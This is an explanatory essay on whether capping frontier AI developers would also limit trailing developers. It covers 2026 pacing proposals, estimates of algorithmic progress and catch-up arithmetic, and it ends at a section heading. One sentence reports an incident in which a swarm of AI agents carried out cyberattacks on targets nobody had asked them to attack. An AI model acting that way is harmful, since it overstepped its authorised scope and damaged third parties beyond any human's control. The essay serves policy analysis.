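# Does Capping the AI Frontier Also Cap What Trailing Developers Can Reach?

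## The question, the terms and the two positions

A cap on frontier AI is a limit, set by law or agreement, on how far developers may advance the most capable AI models. The frontier means those models and the few laboratories that make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trailing developers are all the others who train or adapt models, including universities, open-source groups, smaller firms and most foreign laboratories. Several proposals from 2026 would limit frontier laboratories but not trailing developers. Whether such a limit would also hold back trailing developers depends on how far they can progress on their own.

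Suppose the leading laboratories stop improving their models today, while a university group with a few hundred chips and a laboratory in Hangzhou with many thousands carry on. Neither can afford a training run like the ones behind the leaders' models, but both can look for cheaper training methods and read what the other publishes. After some years, one of them may reach the point where the leaders stopped, and a limit on the leaders would not keep it from going further. Or both may fall short because they never have enough money or machines.

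### Four terms

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training means adjusting them repeatedly until the output is good. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. A laptop that does a trillion operations a second would need more than 300,000 years for a run of 10^25 operations. A large laboratory finishes one in weeks or months by using many thousands of specialized chips at once. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, ranks access to those chips as the most important ingredient of AI development. Chips are also physical objects that a government can count, which explains much of the interest in using them to limit AI.

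Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods or data that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a student needs 300 hours to pass an exam with a bad textbook and 100 hours with a good one, the good textbook gives a compute-equivalent gain of three, the factor by which a new method cuts the effort. Studying the good book for 300 hours is therefore equivalent to studying the bad one for 900. Effective compute applies the same idea to training. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, relative to a base year. A regulator who limits operations limits the compute a developer can use, but not the efficiency of its methods.

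An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users of a closed model receive only its outputs. Once weights are released, people can pass them on, and the developer cannot recall them. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialized hardware and others run on a personal device. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the general gap at about six months and describes it as steady for several years. Both figures measure the gap while the leading developers are still advancing.

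Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A small firm might ask a leading model a hundred thousand tax questions, then train a cheap model of its own on the answers. The firm gets much of the leading model's skill at a fraction of the original cost, but it needs a stronger model to copy from.

### Tool level

Many people who want a cap would set it at the point where AI is still a tool. The most relevant account of that point here is Aguirre (2023), *Keep the Future Human*, an essay whose current version dates from March 2025. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He wants developers to stop short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he thinks the usual definition, "human-level AI", is too vague to mark the line because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks, and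 existing systems already outdo people at some things. The essay's website, Keep The Future Human, defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (roughly the range of things a system can do) and high intelligence (roughly how well it does them).

A system can score high on one or two of intelligence, generality and autonomy and still be a tool. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any chemist counts as very intelligent, but it does one thing, and only when somebody runs it. A self-driving car acts on its own but can do little besides drive. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject, but only when asked, is general but not very autonomous. Aguirre calls the alternative to AGI "Tool AI". Tool level is therefore the level of capability at which AI does bounded tasks under human direction and is not a general, autonomous agent.

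The three properties come in degrees, so the line is hard to place. Companies already run their leading models as agents that work through long tasks with little supervision, so stopping the laboratories today may not be the same policy as stopping them at tool level.

The definition concerns what a system can do, in terms of its autonomy, generality and intelligence, but the caps that Keep The Future Human recommends to enforce it are hard limits on computational power, backed by law and hardware. Aguirre does not expect these caps to ruin the industry. In the chapter on Tool AI, he predicts that companies would turn from making models bigger to making smaller ones better, more diverse and more specialized. He means this as reassurance, but work on making small models better is largely algorithmic progress, which would continue under the caps.

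### Three kinds of cap

The university group and the Hangzhou laboratory would fare quite differently depending on what sort of cap the world adopted.

A leader-only cap limits the frontier laboratories, or one country's laboratories, and leaves everyone else free. Under such a cap, the university group may do whatever it can afford, and the laboratory in Hangzhou may too, unless China has agreed to a cap of its own.

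A universal compute cap limits the computation that anyone may use to train a model, whatever the model can do. The university group would probably never come near it. The foreign laboratory might, and would have to stay below it if its government enforced the rule. Both could still build any model their methods could produce within the cap.

A universal capability cap limits how capable anyone's model may be, however little it cost to train. It is the only one of the three that would still apply to the university group once it found a way to match the frontier on a few hundred chips. It is hard to enforce, because the enforcer must measure capability reliably and know about training runs small enough to fit in an ordinary server room.

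### What people proposed in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible without necessarily stopping. They don't ask for a cap, but because they want to be able to pace the frontier, a rule in the spirit of *Pacing the Frontier* would most naturally be a leader-only cap that covered the leaders in several countries. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, added a comment to the statement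 that this "works only if it is done internationally".

About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, attached specific numbers to the idea in *How to pace the US frontier*. Under one of its options, frontier companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. This option limits compute, but it is still a leader-only cap because it applies only to how frontier companies divide up their own machines. The AI Futures Project argues that it would slow Chinese laboratories as well, since they would have weaker American models to distill from and less worth stealing.

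Amodei (2026) published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. He wrote that two developments had persuaded him. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting, and he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among frontier companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

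Amodei was firmer on this in November, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's summary, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). One principle would require a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly stronger model may help to improve later ones. Another would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted its own 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

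So Amodei is proposing a leader-only limit, and mostly a limit on speed. Capability may keep rising as long as safety keeps up. The effect on timing could be small: the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of about two months to the full automation of AI research from a 60-to-90-day wait, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Chinese laboratories enter the plan by a separate route. Amodei would restrain them with tighter export controls, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that he supports for the purpose. That would leave them free to train what they liked on the chips they could get. (OpenAI has put forward capability limits of its own.)

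Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want something much stricter. The bill they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would bar any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. A system that someone could easily modify to meet the first standard also counts. The definition doesn't depend on how much compute the developer used, so the bill sets a universal capability cap, at least as far as American law reaches, and it applies to the university group as well as to OpenAI. The bill draws the line somewhat differently from Aguirre, because a system with great intelligence and generality but little autonomy could count as a tool under his definition and still be illegal under the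 bill.

Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the pause covers the most advanced systems. While it lasted, it would therefore work much like a leader-only cap on American laboratories. The sponsors would rely on international agreements and export controls for the rest of the world. In September, Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but that was before the Democrats' gains in the November midterms.

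### Is stopping the frontier enough?

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, makes the most direct case that capping the frontier also caps what trailing developers can reach. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, and so has a stake in their staying legal.

According to danielms, the danger is recursive self-improvement that continues until nobody can contain the result. Starting it requires models that can do AI research over long stretches, and a great deal of compute for experiments and training. Current open-weight models are not intelligent enough and cannot work for long enough, and laboratories outside the frontier lack the compute. The leaders' internal models are far ahead in AI research, and the gap is probably widening. From this, danielms concludes that only the frontier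 laboratories can take the dangerous step soon, and that stopping them is the necessary measure. In danielms's view, a ban on open-weight models or data centers might sometimes help, but it is not required and could backfire. Because the companies will not restrain themselves, danielms calls for outside regulation and points to the Sanders–Casar bill. The argument requires a cap only on the leaders. The AI Futures Project's point about distillation gives it some further support, because trailing developers who rely partly on the leaders' models would slow down when the leaders did.

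People on the other side accept that the compute gap exists but doubt that it will last. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. A group with a hundredth of the leaders' compute could then reproduce the leaders' frozen models in a little over four years, and a group with a ten-thousandth in a little over eight. If the decline were slower, this would take longer. The gap becomes permanent only if the decline ends before the smaller group reaches the leaders' capability. A universal compute cap has the same weakness, because better methods let developers build more capable models within the same limit on operations.

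Some people who worry about trailing developers conclude that the limit has to be on hardware. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, for example, estimates that open-source models trail the frontier by between a few months and a year and a half. It argues that this lag defeats every approach to safety except a moratorium on hardware, the only physical choke point in the AI supply chain. Strictly speaking, trailing developers could still advance under such a moratorium, because existing chips would remain and people would keep finding better ways to use them.

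The two camps are partly talking about different time periods. danielms's claim that open-weight models are "not the immediate problem" is about the next few years, and someone could accept it and still expect a leader-only cap to fail in ten years. They do disagree about the yearly decline in the arithmetic. The argument that such a cap will fail depends on that decline continuing after the best-funded research groups have stopped work, and on it reaching developers who could never afford the large experiments that some of the improvements may require.

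## What better algorithms do to a moving leader and to a stopped one

Leaders can use better algorithms too, so a yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability doesn't by itself bring trailing developers any closer to them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines how falling costs affect large and small developers. In one of its examples, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because computation became cheaper and better algorithms needed less of it.

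### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe training as a conversion in two steps. An investment of i dollars buys b operations, and b operations produce a system with performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h depends on the price of hardware, and f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same investment yields a higher p each year. On a graph with investment along the bottom and performance up the side, the curve moves up and to the left.

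Reading that graph horizontally shows the access effect: a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Reading it vertically shows the performance effect: a given budget buys more performance each year. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe had already described both effects for data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which examined who gains if AI systems can learn from fewer examples. Pilz and colleagues applied the idea to compute.

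Performance in this sense is a direct measurement, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. Capability is what the system can do in practice, and it may appear suddenly as performance rises. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a mid-sized firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget, and a capability none of them can yet afford. The first round of improvements brings it within the large company's budget, the second within the firm's, and the third within the individual's. By then the large company has had two more rounds of improvement and is well past that capability. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary of the work, calls the time between the leader first reaching a capability and many others reproducing it a "critical period", in which governments can prepare defenses.

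### Why a moving leader stays ahead

If a new method makes everyone's training three times as efficient, a developer with a hundred times its rival's compute still has a hundred times the effective compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, applies this to the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. A method that helped all three firms equally would not narrow that gap.

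For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that developers have only the models they train themselves. Dropping the first two assumptions mostly helps the leaders. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The leading companies have also become more secretive about their methods. Dropping the third assumption helps trailing developers, who can download open-weight models, pay to use closed ones, or, in the case of some governments, try to steal them.

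### Ceilings

The leader's advantage shrinks when extra performance stops being possible or useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and even a company with a vast budget can't do much better now. A voice control that only has to recognize twenty commands gains little from a larger vocabulary. Pilz and colleagues call such limits performance ceilings. A ceiling weakens the performance effect for developers who have reached it but leaves the access effect intact, so costs keep falling for those below the ceiling, and they catch up.

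Diminishing returns can also narrow the gap between a leader and a trailing developer, even without a hard ceiling. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times more each year. Both benefit from cheaper chips (1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times a year). The paper measures the gap in loss, the error a language model makes in predicting text, which falls more and more slowly as compute rises. With its numbers, the gap widens for a little over three years and then shrinks toward zero, even though the leader's spending keeps growing.

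The result depends heavily on the choice of measure. A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), proves that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, because both developers approach the same limit. On a measure without one, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow (given some mild conditions on its growth). For example, the share of one-hour programming tasks that a system completes cannot exceed 100 percent, so the small developer eventually draws close. But the length of the longest task it can complete has no upper limit, so the leader may stay ahead for good on that measure. Both patterns can appear in chess, where the strongest engines may keep improving against one another even though any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion.

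For dangerous capabilities, Fogelson and colleagues think the fixed threshold is often what matters. If the harm comes once a system can guide a novice through making a weapon, it helps little that somebody else has a better system. They argue that, on such measures, controls on a rival's compute delay the rival but do not hold it back permanently.

### A ceiling made by law

The ceilings in Pilz and colleagues' model come from technology or from the limits of what is useful. A leader-only cap that froze the leaders' capability would impose a legal ceiling with the same effect. The leaders could no longer turn better algorithms into more capable systems, while the access effect would keep lowering the cost of reaching the level at which they had stopped. Pilz and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows directly from their model.

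A legal ceiling is also weaker than a natural one for two reasons. A trailing developer who reaches 100 percent accuracy at reading digits can't improve any further, but one who reaches a legal cap on AI would be free to continue. And people reach a practical ceiling when more performance is no longer worth much, whereas a government would cap AI while more capability was still valuable, so trailing developers would still be rewarded for passing the leaders.

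Pilz and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they discuss a voluntary pause among frontier developers. They expect a pause to work only while few others can build the systems in question. During a long pause, the access effect would gradually let more developers build them. They say that preventing this might require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and that even these measures might not fully control the spread.

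### How long it would take to draw level

Suppose the leader stops after a training run of F operations. A trailing developer can afford T operations at that moment. Each year, better methods multiply the efficiency of training by a, and the developer's own compute grows by a factor of h. After t years its effective compute, measured against the methods in use when the leader stopped, is T × (a × h)^t. It matches the leader when this equals F. Taking logarithms gives

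t = ln(F/T) / (ln a + ln h)

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, uses the same kind of arithmetic to check its own estimates. It compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the newer of which took about a tenth of the training compute. At an improvement of 60 times a year, a model trained with that much less compute should have matched the older one after 7.1 months. Alibaba released the newer model after 7.5 months, and it did better than the older one. This is a single pair, chosen partly because both models were unusually efficient, so it supports the arithmetic more than any particular value of a.

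The examples here use a = 3, an older estimate that covers only the first and largest stage of training, and a = 20, the MIRI author's forecast for 2026. The times below are for a trailing developer whose compute stays constant (h = 1).

| Leader's compute relative to the trailing developer's | Years to draw level at a = 3 | Years to draw level at a = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 times | 4.2 | 1.5 |
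| 10,000 times | 8.4 | 3.1 |

The first row is roughly the position of a well-funded Chinese laboratory, and the last row is closer to that of a university group. The largest data center that Epoch AI knows of has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and a ten-thousandth of that is 150 chips.

Catch-up time grows with the logarithm of the gap, so a developer 10,000 times behind needs only twice as long as one 100 times behind. The rate of improvement matters much more. Going from a = 3 to a = 20 cuts every figure by nearly two-thirds. A supporter of a leader-only cap who wants time for safety research could be content with the middle column, where a hundredfold gap takes four years to close, a long time in AI. In the right-hand column, the same cap gives a year and a half.

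The trailing developer's compute would probably not stay constant. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reports that a fixed budget buys 1.3 times as much compute each year. With h = 1.3 and a = 3, a hundredfold gap closes in 3.4 years instead of 4.2. A newer figure from Epoch AI, based on the chips customers bought from 2023 to 2025, is 49 percent a year (range 36 to 66 percent), which shortens the time to about 3.1 years. A company that also raised its budget would need less time, and one that export controls had cut off from new chips would need more.

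The formula also gives the time a trailing developer needs to reach a moving leader's present level, because that level is a fixed target. With a hundredfold gap, a = 3 and h = 1, the developer gets there in 4.2 years whether or not the leader moves on. By then, the developer would have caught up with a leader that had stopped, while a leader that had kept increasing training compute fivefold a year and used the same better methods would have about 85,000 times its original effective compute.

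A speed limit such as Amodei's falls between these cases. If the rules let the leader's effective compute grow by a factor of s each year, the time becomes

t = ln(F/T) / (ln a + ln h − ln s)

With s = 2, a = 3 and h = 1, a hundredfold gap takes 11.4 years to close. By then both developers have about 2,600 times the leader's original effective compute, so the slower leader stays ahead for longer, but neither developer has stayed at tool level. If s is at least a × h, the trailing developer never catches up.

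Capping the leaders' compute but not how they use it amounts to setting s equal to a. The leaders keep improving their algorithms, so trailing developers gain on them only by getting more compute. At h = 1.3, a hundredfold gap would take more than 17 years to close. The leaders would keep their lead, but only because their own capability was still rising, which the cap was supposed to prevent.

### The same arithmetic under universal caps

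A universal compute cap can fail even if nobody overtakes the leaders. Suppose a system beyond tool level would take D operations to train with today's methods, and the law forbids any run larger than K. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of a each year, the cap keeps everyone below that level for ln(D/K) / ln a years. Budget growth doesn't affect this time, because the law sets the largest run. If regulators set K at a tenth of D, better algorithms use up that safety margin in 2.1 years at a = 3 and in 0.8 years at a = 20. The leaders reach that level first, because they can afford to train at the limit, and they do so legally.

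*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. It states that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run at the legal limit would be as good as a run of 10^26 operations today. This is a main reason the draft also restricts research on algorithms.

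*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) studies a regime of this kind and identifies two consequences of continued algorithmic progress: regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and dangerous training would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. At a = 3, keeping the capability reachable under the threshold constant would mean cutting the threshold to a third of its value every year, from 10^24 operations to about 10^22 in a little over four years. Each cut would bring more university groups and small firms under the rule.

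A universal capability cap needs no such adjustment. If the cap is set where the leaders stopped, trailing developers reach it when the formula predicts and then have to stop too. The overtaking time is therefore how long governments have to extend their supervision to these developers. At a = 3, governments would need to be supervising developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute after two years, and after eight years those with a ten-thousandth, who are far more numerous and much harder to find.

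### What the formula takes for granted

All of these figures depend on five premises.

- The rate has to hold steady. If methods improve threefold in the first year and each later year's gain is the square root of the one before (3, then 1.73, then 1.32), the total never exceeds ninefold. A developer who starts ten times behind never catches up.

- Small developers have to get the full benefit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that most past improvements in the main stage of language-model training gave larger gains in larger runs, so that a hard limit on the size of runs would hold better than people had thought. If a university group gets a factor of 2 a year where the largest developers get 3, its ten-thousandfold gap takes 13.3 years to close instead of 8.4. Some methods do work at small scale, though. Experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*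 (2025) found a combined compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5 on small models.

- Someone has to go on doing the research. The measured values of a come from years in which the leaders were working as hard as they could, and a cap might take many of the best-funded researchers off the problem. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that limits on compute would have to be very tight to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but losing the researchers is a different matter from losing the chips.

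- Trailing developers must be able to make progress without a leader to learn from. Part of the measured catch-up comes from distillation and from copying ideas. A stopped leader's models could still serve as teachers if people kept access to them, but mainly for getting up to the leader's level. As Epoch AI points out, only a developer's own innovations give it a chance of going past.

- There must be no minimum amount of compute for a given capability, or at least none that matters over the period in question. Taken literally, the formula has no minimum. At a = 3, a training run of 10^26 operations shrinks in 25 years to about two minutes' work for a laptop that does a trillion operations a second. The decline must presumably end somewhere before that.

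## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

The catch-up rates of 3 and 20 times a year used above come from two studies that cover different years and count different kinds of improvement. Other published estimates fall both between and outside these figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses such a rate to model whether AI research could keep speeding itself up without more chips or people. Published estimates of this rate differed by about a factor of ten, more than those of any other input to the model.

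### About threefold a year, 2012 to 2023

The figure of 3 goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and recorded each one's number of parameters (N), amount of training text (D) and loss L on standard test texts. They then fitted a formula in which a model's effective size and effective data grow with the year t, even if N and D stay the same:

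L = A / (N × e^(g_N t))^α + B / (D × e^(g_D t))^β

The first term is the error from having too small a model, and the second is the error from having too little text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so training efficiency grows at a rate of g_N + g_D. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years. The best fit gave a halving time of about eight months, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from a factor of 5.3 a year down to 1.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, a factor of 2 to 6 a year, also from a 2024 study.

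Ho and colleagues left out everything after pre-training (the first stage of training), such as the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason at length.

Their formula also assumes that every laboratory's methods are equally good in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that methods differ, and that laboratories decide how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If laboratories with better methods use smaller training runs, while those with worse methods compensate with larger ones, an estimate based only on training run sizes and scores will understate how much size helps and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the estimate of progress over time will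 be too low.

Whitfill has some evidence that the estimate is too high. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too large. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would mean that efficiency rises by about 13 percent a year instead of tripling. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, and the two values of β could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data.

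In 2026, Epoch AI published a review of the literature by a researcher who co-wrote the original study and who calls Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The review also recalculates the original study's confidence interval on updated data and gets a much wider range, a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year. Even so, 13 percent a year is hard to reconcile with a comparison in the same review. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on a standard test of knowledge. At 13 percent a year, methods would have improved less than twofold over those five years. From this comparison, the review estimates that they improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

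### 16 to 60 times a year, 2023 to 2025

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, uses newer models and a simpler method. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For several score levels, he then tracked how the least compute any model had used to reach that level changed over time.

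The first model in the data to reach a score of 20 was GPT-4, in March 2023. By September 2025, 51 models had reached that score, but only eight of them had set a new record for the least training compute used to reach it, the last in July 2025. Scher fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date for only those eight models. The line falls by 0.93 powers of ten a year, so the compute needed for a score of 20 fell about 8.6-fold a year (10^0.93), or about 150-fold over the 28 months from March 2023 to July 2025.

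The same procedure can give badly wrong results when the points are few or close together. At a score of 45, it implies that the compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach that level, in February 2025, after an unusually large training run. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, but methods had not improved that much in a week. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns of a more extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on a fifth of the compute. A careless analyst could extrapolate that to a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year.

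Scher summarizes the rate of decline across score levels in two ways. The median is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average, with weights he chose by judgment, is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. A critic objected that the result depended heavily on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both widely thought to have used compute wastefully. When Scher left them out, the weighted average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure. His forecast for 2026, which also takes older studies into account, was 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

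Some features of the data probably push even the median up. Part of newer models' scores may come from training aimed at the benchmarks. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use, and Scher counts only training compute. Still, the critic forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold over the following year, which isn't far from Scher's 20. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes a similar direct comparison, with a central estimate of 10 times a year and a range from 2 to 400. Its preferred statistical method gives 6 times a year.

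### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher measured catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the gain in capability that leading developers get from better methods with the compute they have. Researchers can measure catch-up progress from release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well the old methods would have done with today's compute. Nobody has spent the billions of dollars needed to train a 2019 design at that scale, so researchers extrapolate from smaller runs.

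Catch-up is usually thought to be the faster of the two. The trailing developer knows the goal is achievable, often knows roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) finds that the sources of performance differ between models at the frontier and those below it. The paper analyzes 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It estimates how much of each score came from training compute, improvements shared by the whole field, the developer's own know-how (the "secret sauce") and peculiarities of the model. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5. The training compute of the top-scoring model, meanwhile, rose by a factor of nearly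 5,000, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance.

The factor of 7.5 is far smaller than 5,000, but it compares two periods only about 1.6 years apart. That works out at about 3.4 times a year, slightly faster than Ho and colleagues' rate. The paper therefore shows that the leaders were increasing their compute much faster than this, not that shared progress is slow. A cap could stop that increase.

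The same data show much larger reductions below the frontier. Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6 percent after about 10^23.1 operations, and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18.0 percent after about 10^21.4, a fiftyfold reduction. When Mertens and colleagues also included small developers, the compute needed for a score of 15 percent fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. Even spread over the full two and a half years of data, these reductions are about 5-fold and 36-fold a year. The larger figure may be too high, because picking the lowest-compute model among hundreds tends to select one whose compute has been underestimated.

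Shared progress and developers' own know-how contributed about equally to the fiftyfold saving, but know-how varies widely. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within the same company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Shared progress, at 3.4 times a year, takes about three years to produce a gain that large. A trailing developer could therefore do much better or much worse than any average rate implies.

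### What the improvements consist of

Epoch AI's review estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Its author calls this a best guess that might change from day to day. The later stages of training are particularly hard to measure because companies publish little about them. Early reasoning models seem to have become about ten times more efficient on some science and mathematics tests through their extra training.

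The author also doubts that new algorithms explain most of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a rate of 10 times a year implies a millionfold improvement between them, yet their designs are fairly similar. Much of the difference probably comes from better training data, including text generated by other AI models, and some from methods that help more in larger training runs.

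*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, goes further, estimating that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 total less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. This excludes the switch to the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. The essay's author admits to having no experience of training language models. As a check on its estimate, the essay examines nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. It roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from machine-specific engineering tricks and 8 from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is about a hundredfold in seven years, or 1.9 times a year.

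A university group can save compute by downloading a better public dataset as well as by finding a better algorithm, so the mix of data, algorithmic and engineering gains doesn't by itself make catch-up slower. The mix matters more for how long the gains can last. As the essay points out, engineering tricks can only go so far, since no chip can be busy more than 100 percent of the time.

### Price is a different measure

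Some of the largest reported declines are in the cost of using a model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by a factor of about 13 a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

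This figure is close to some of the estimates for training compute, but it measures how fast the price of an answer is falling. That price depends on the size of the model, how long it runs, the cost of the chips and the seller's profit margin. It can even fall while training compute rises, because a developer can train a small model for longer than usual to make it cheap to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the efficiency gain by looking only at open models, where competition limits margins, and by removing the effect of falling hardware costs. It estimates that the efficiency of running models, not training them, improves by a factor of about 3 a year.

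Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling also depend heavily on the method. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price of a given quality of AI roughly halved each year, while the methods that statistical agencies apply to software showed a fall of only about 10 percent. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models produce much more text for each answer.

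Once a model has been trained, price determines how many people can use its capabilities. But to pass a leader that has stopped, a trailing developer has to pay for training, so the 13-fold figure should not go into the overtaking formula.

### Would these rates hold if the leaders stopped?

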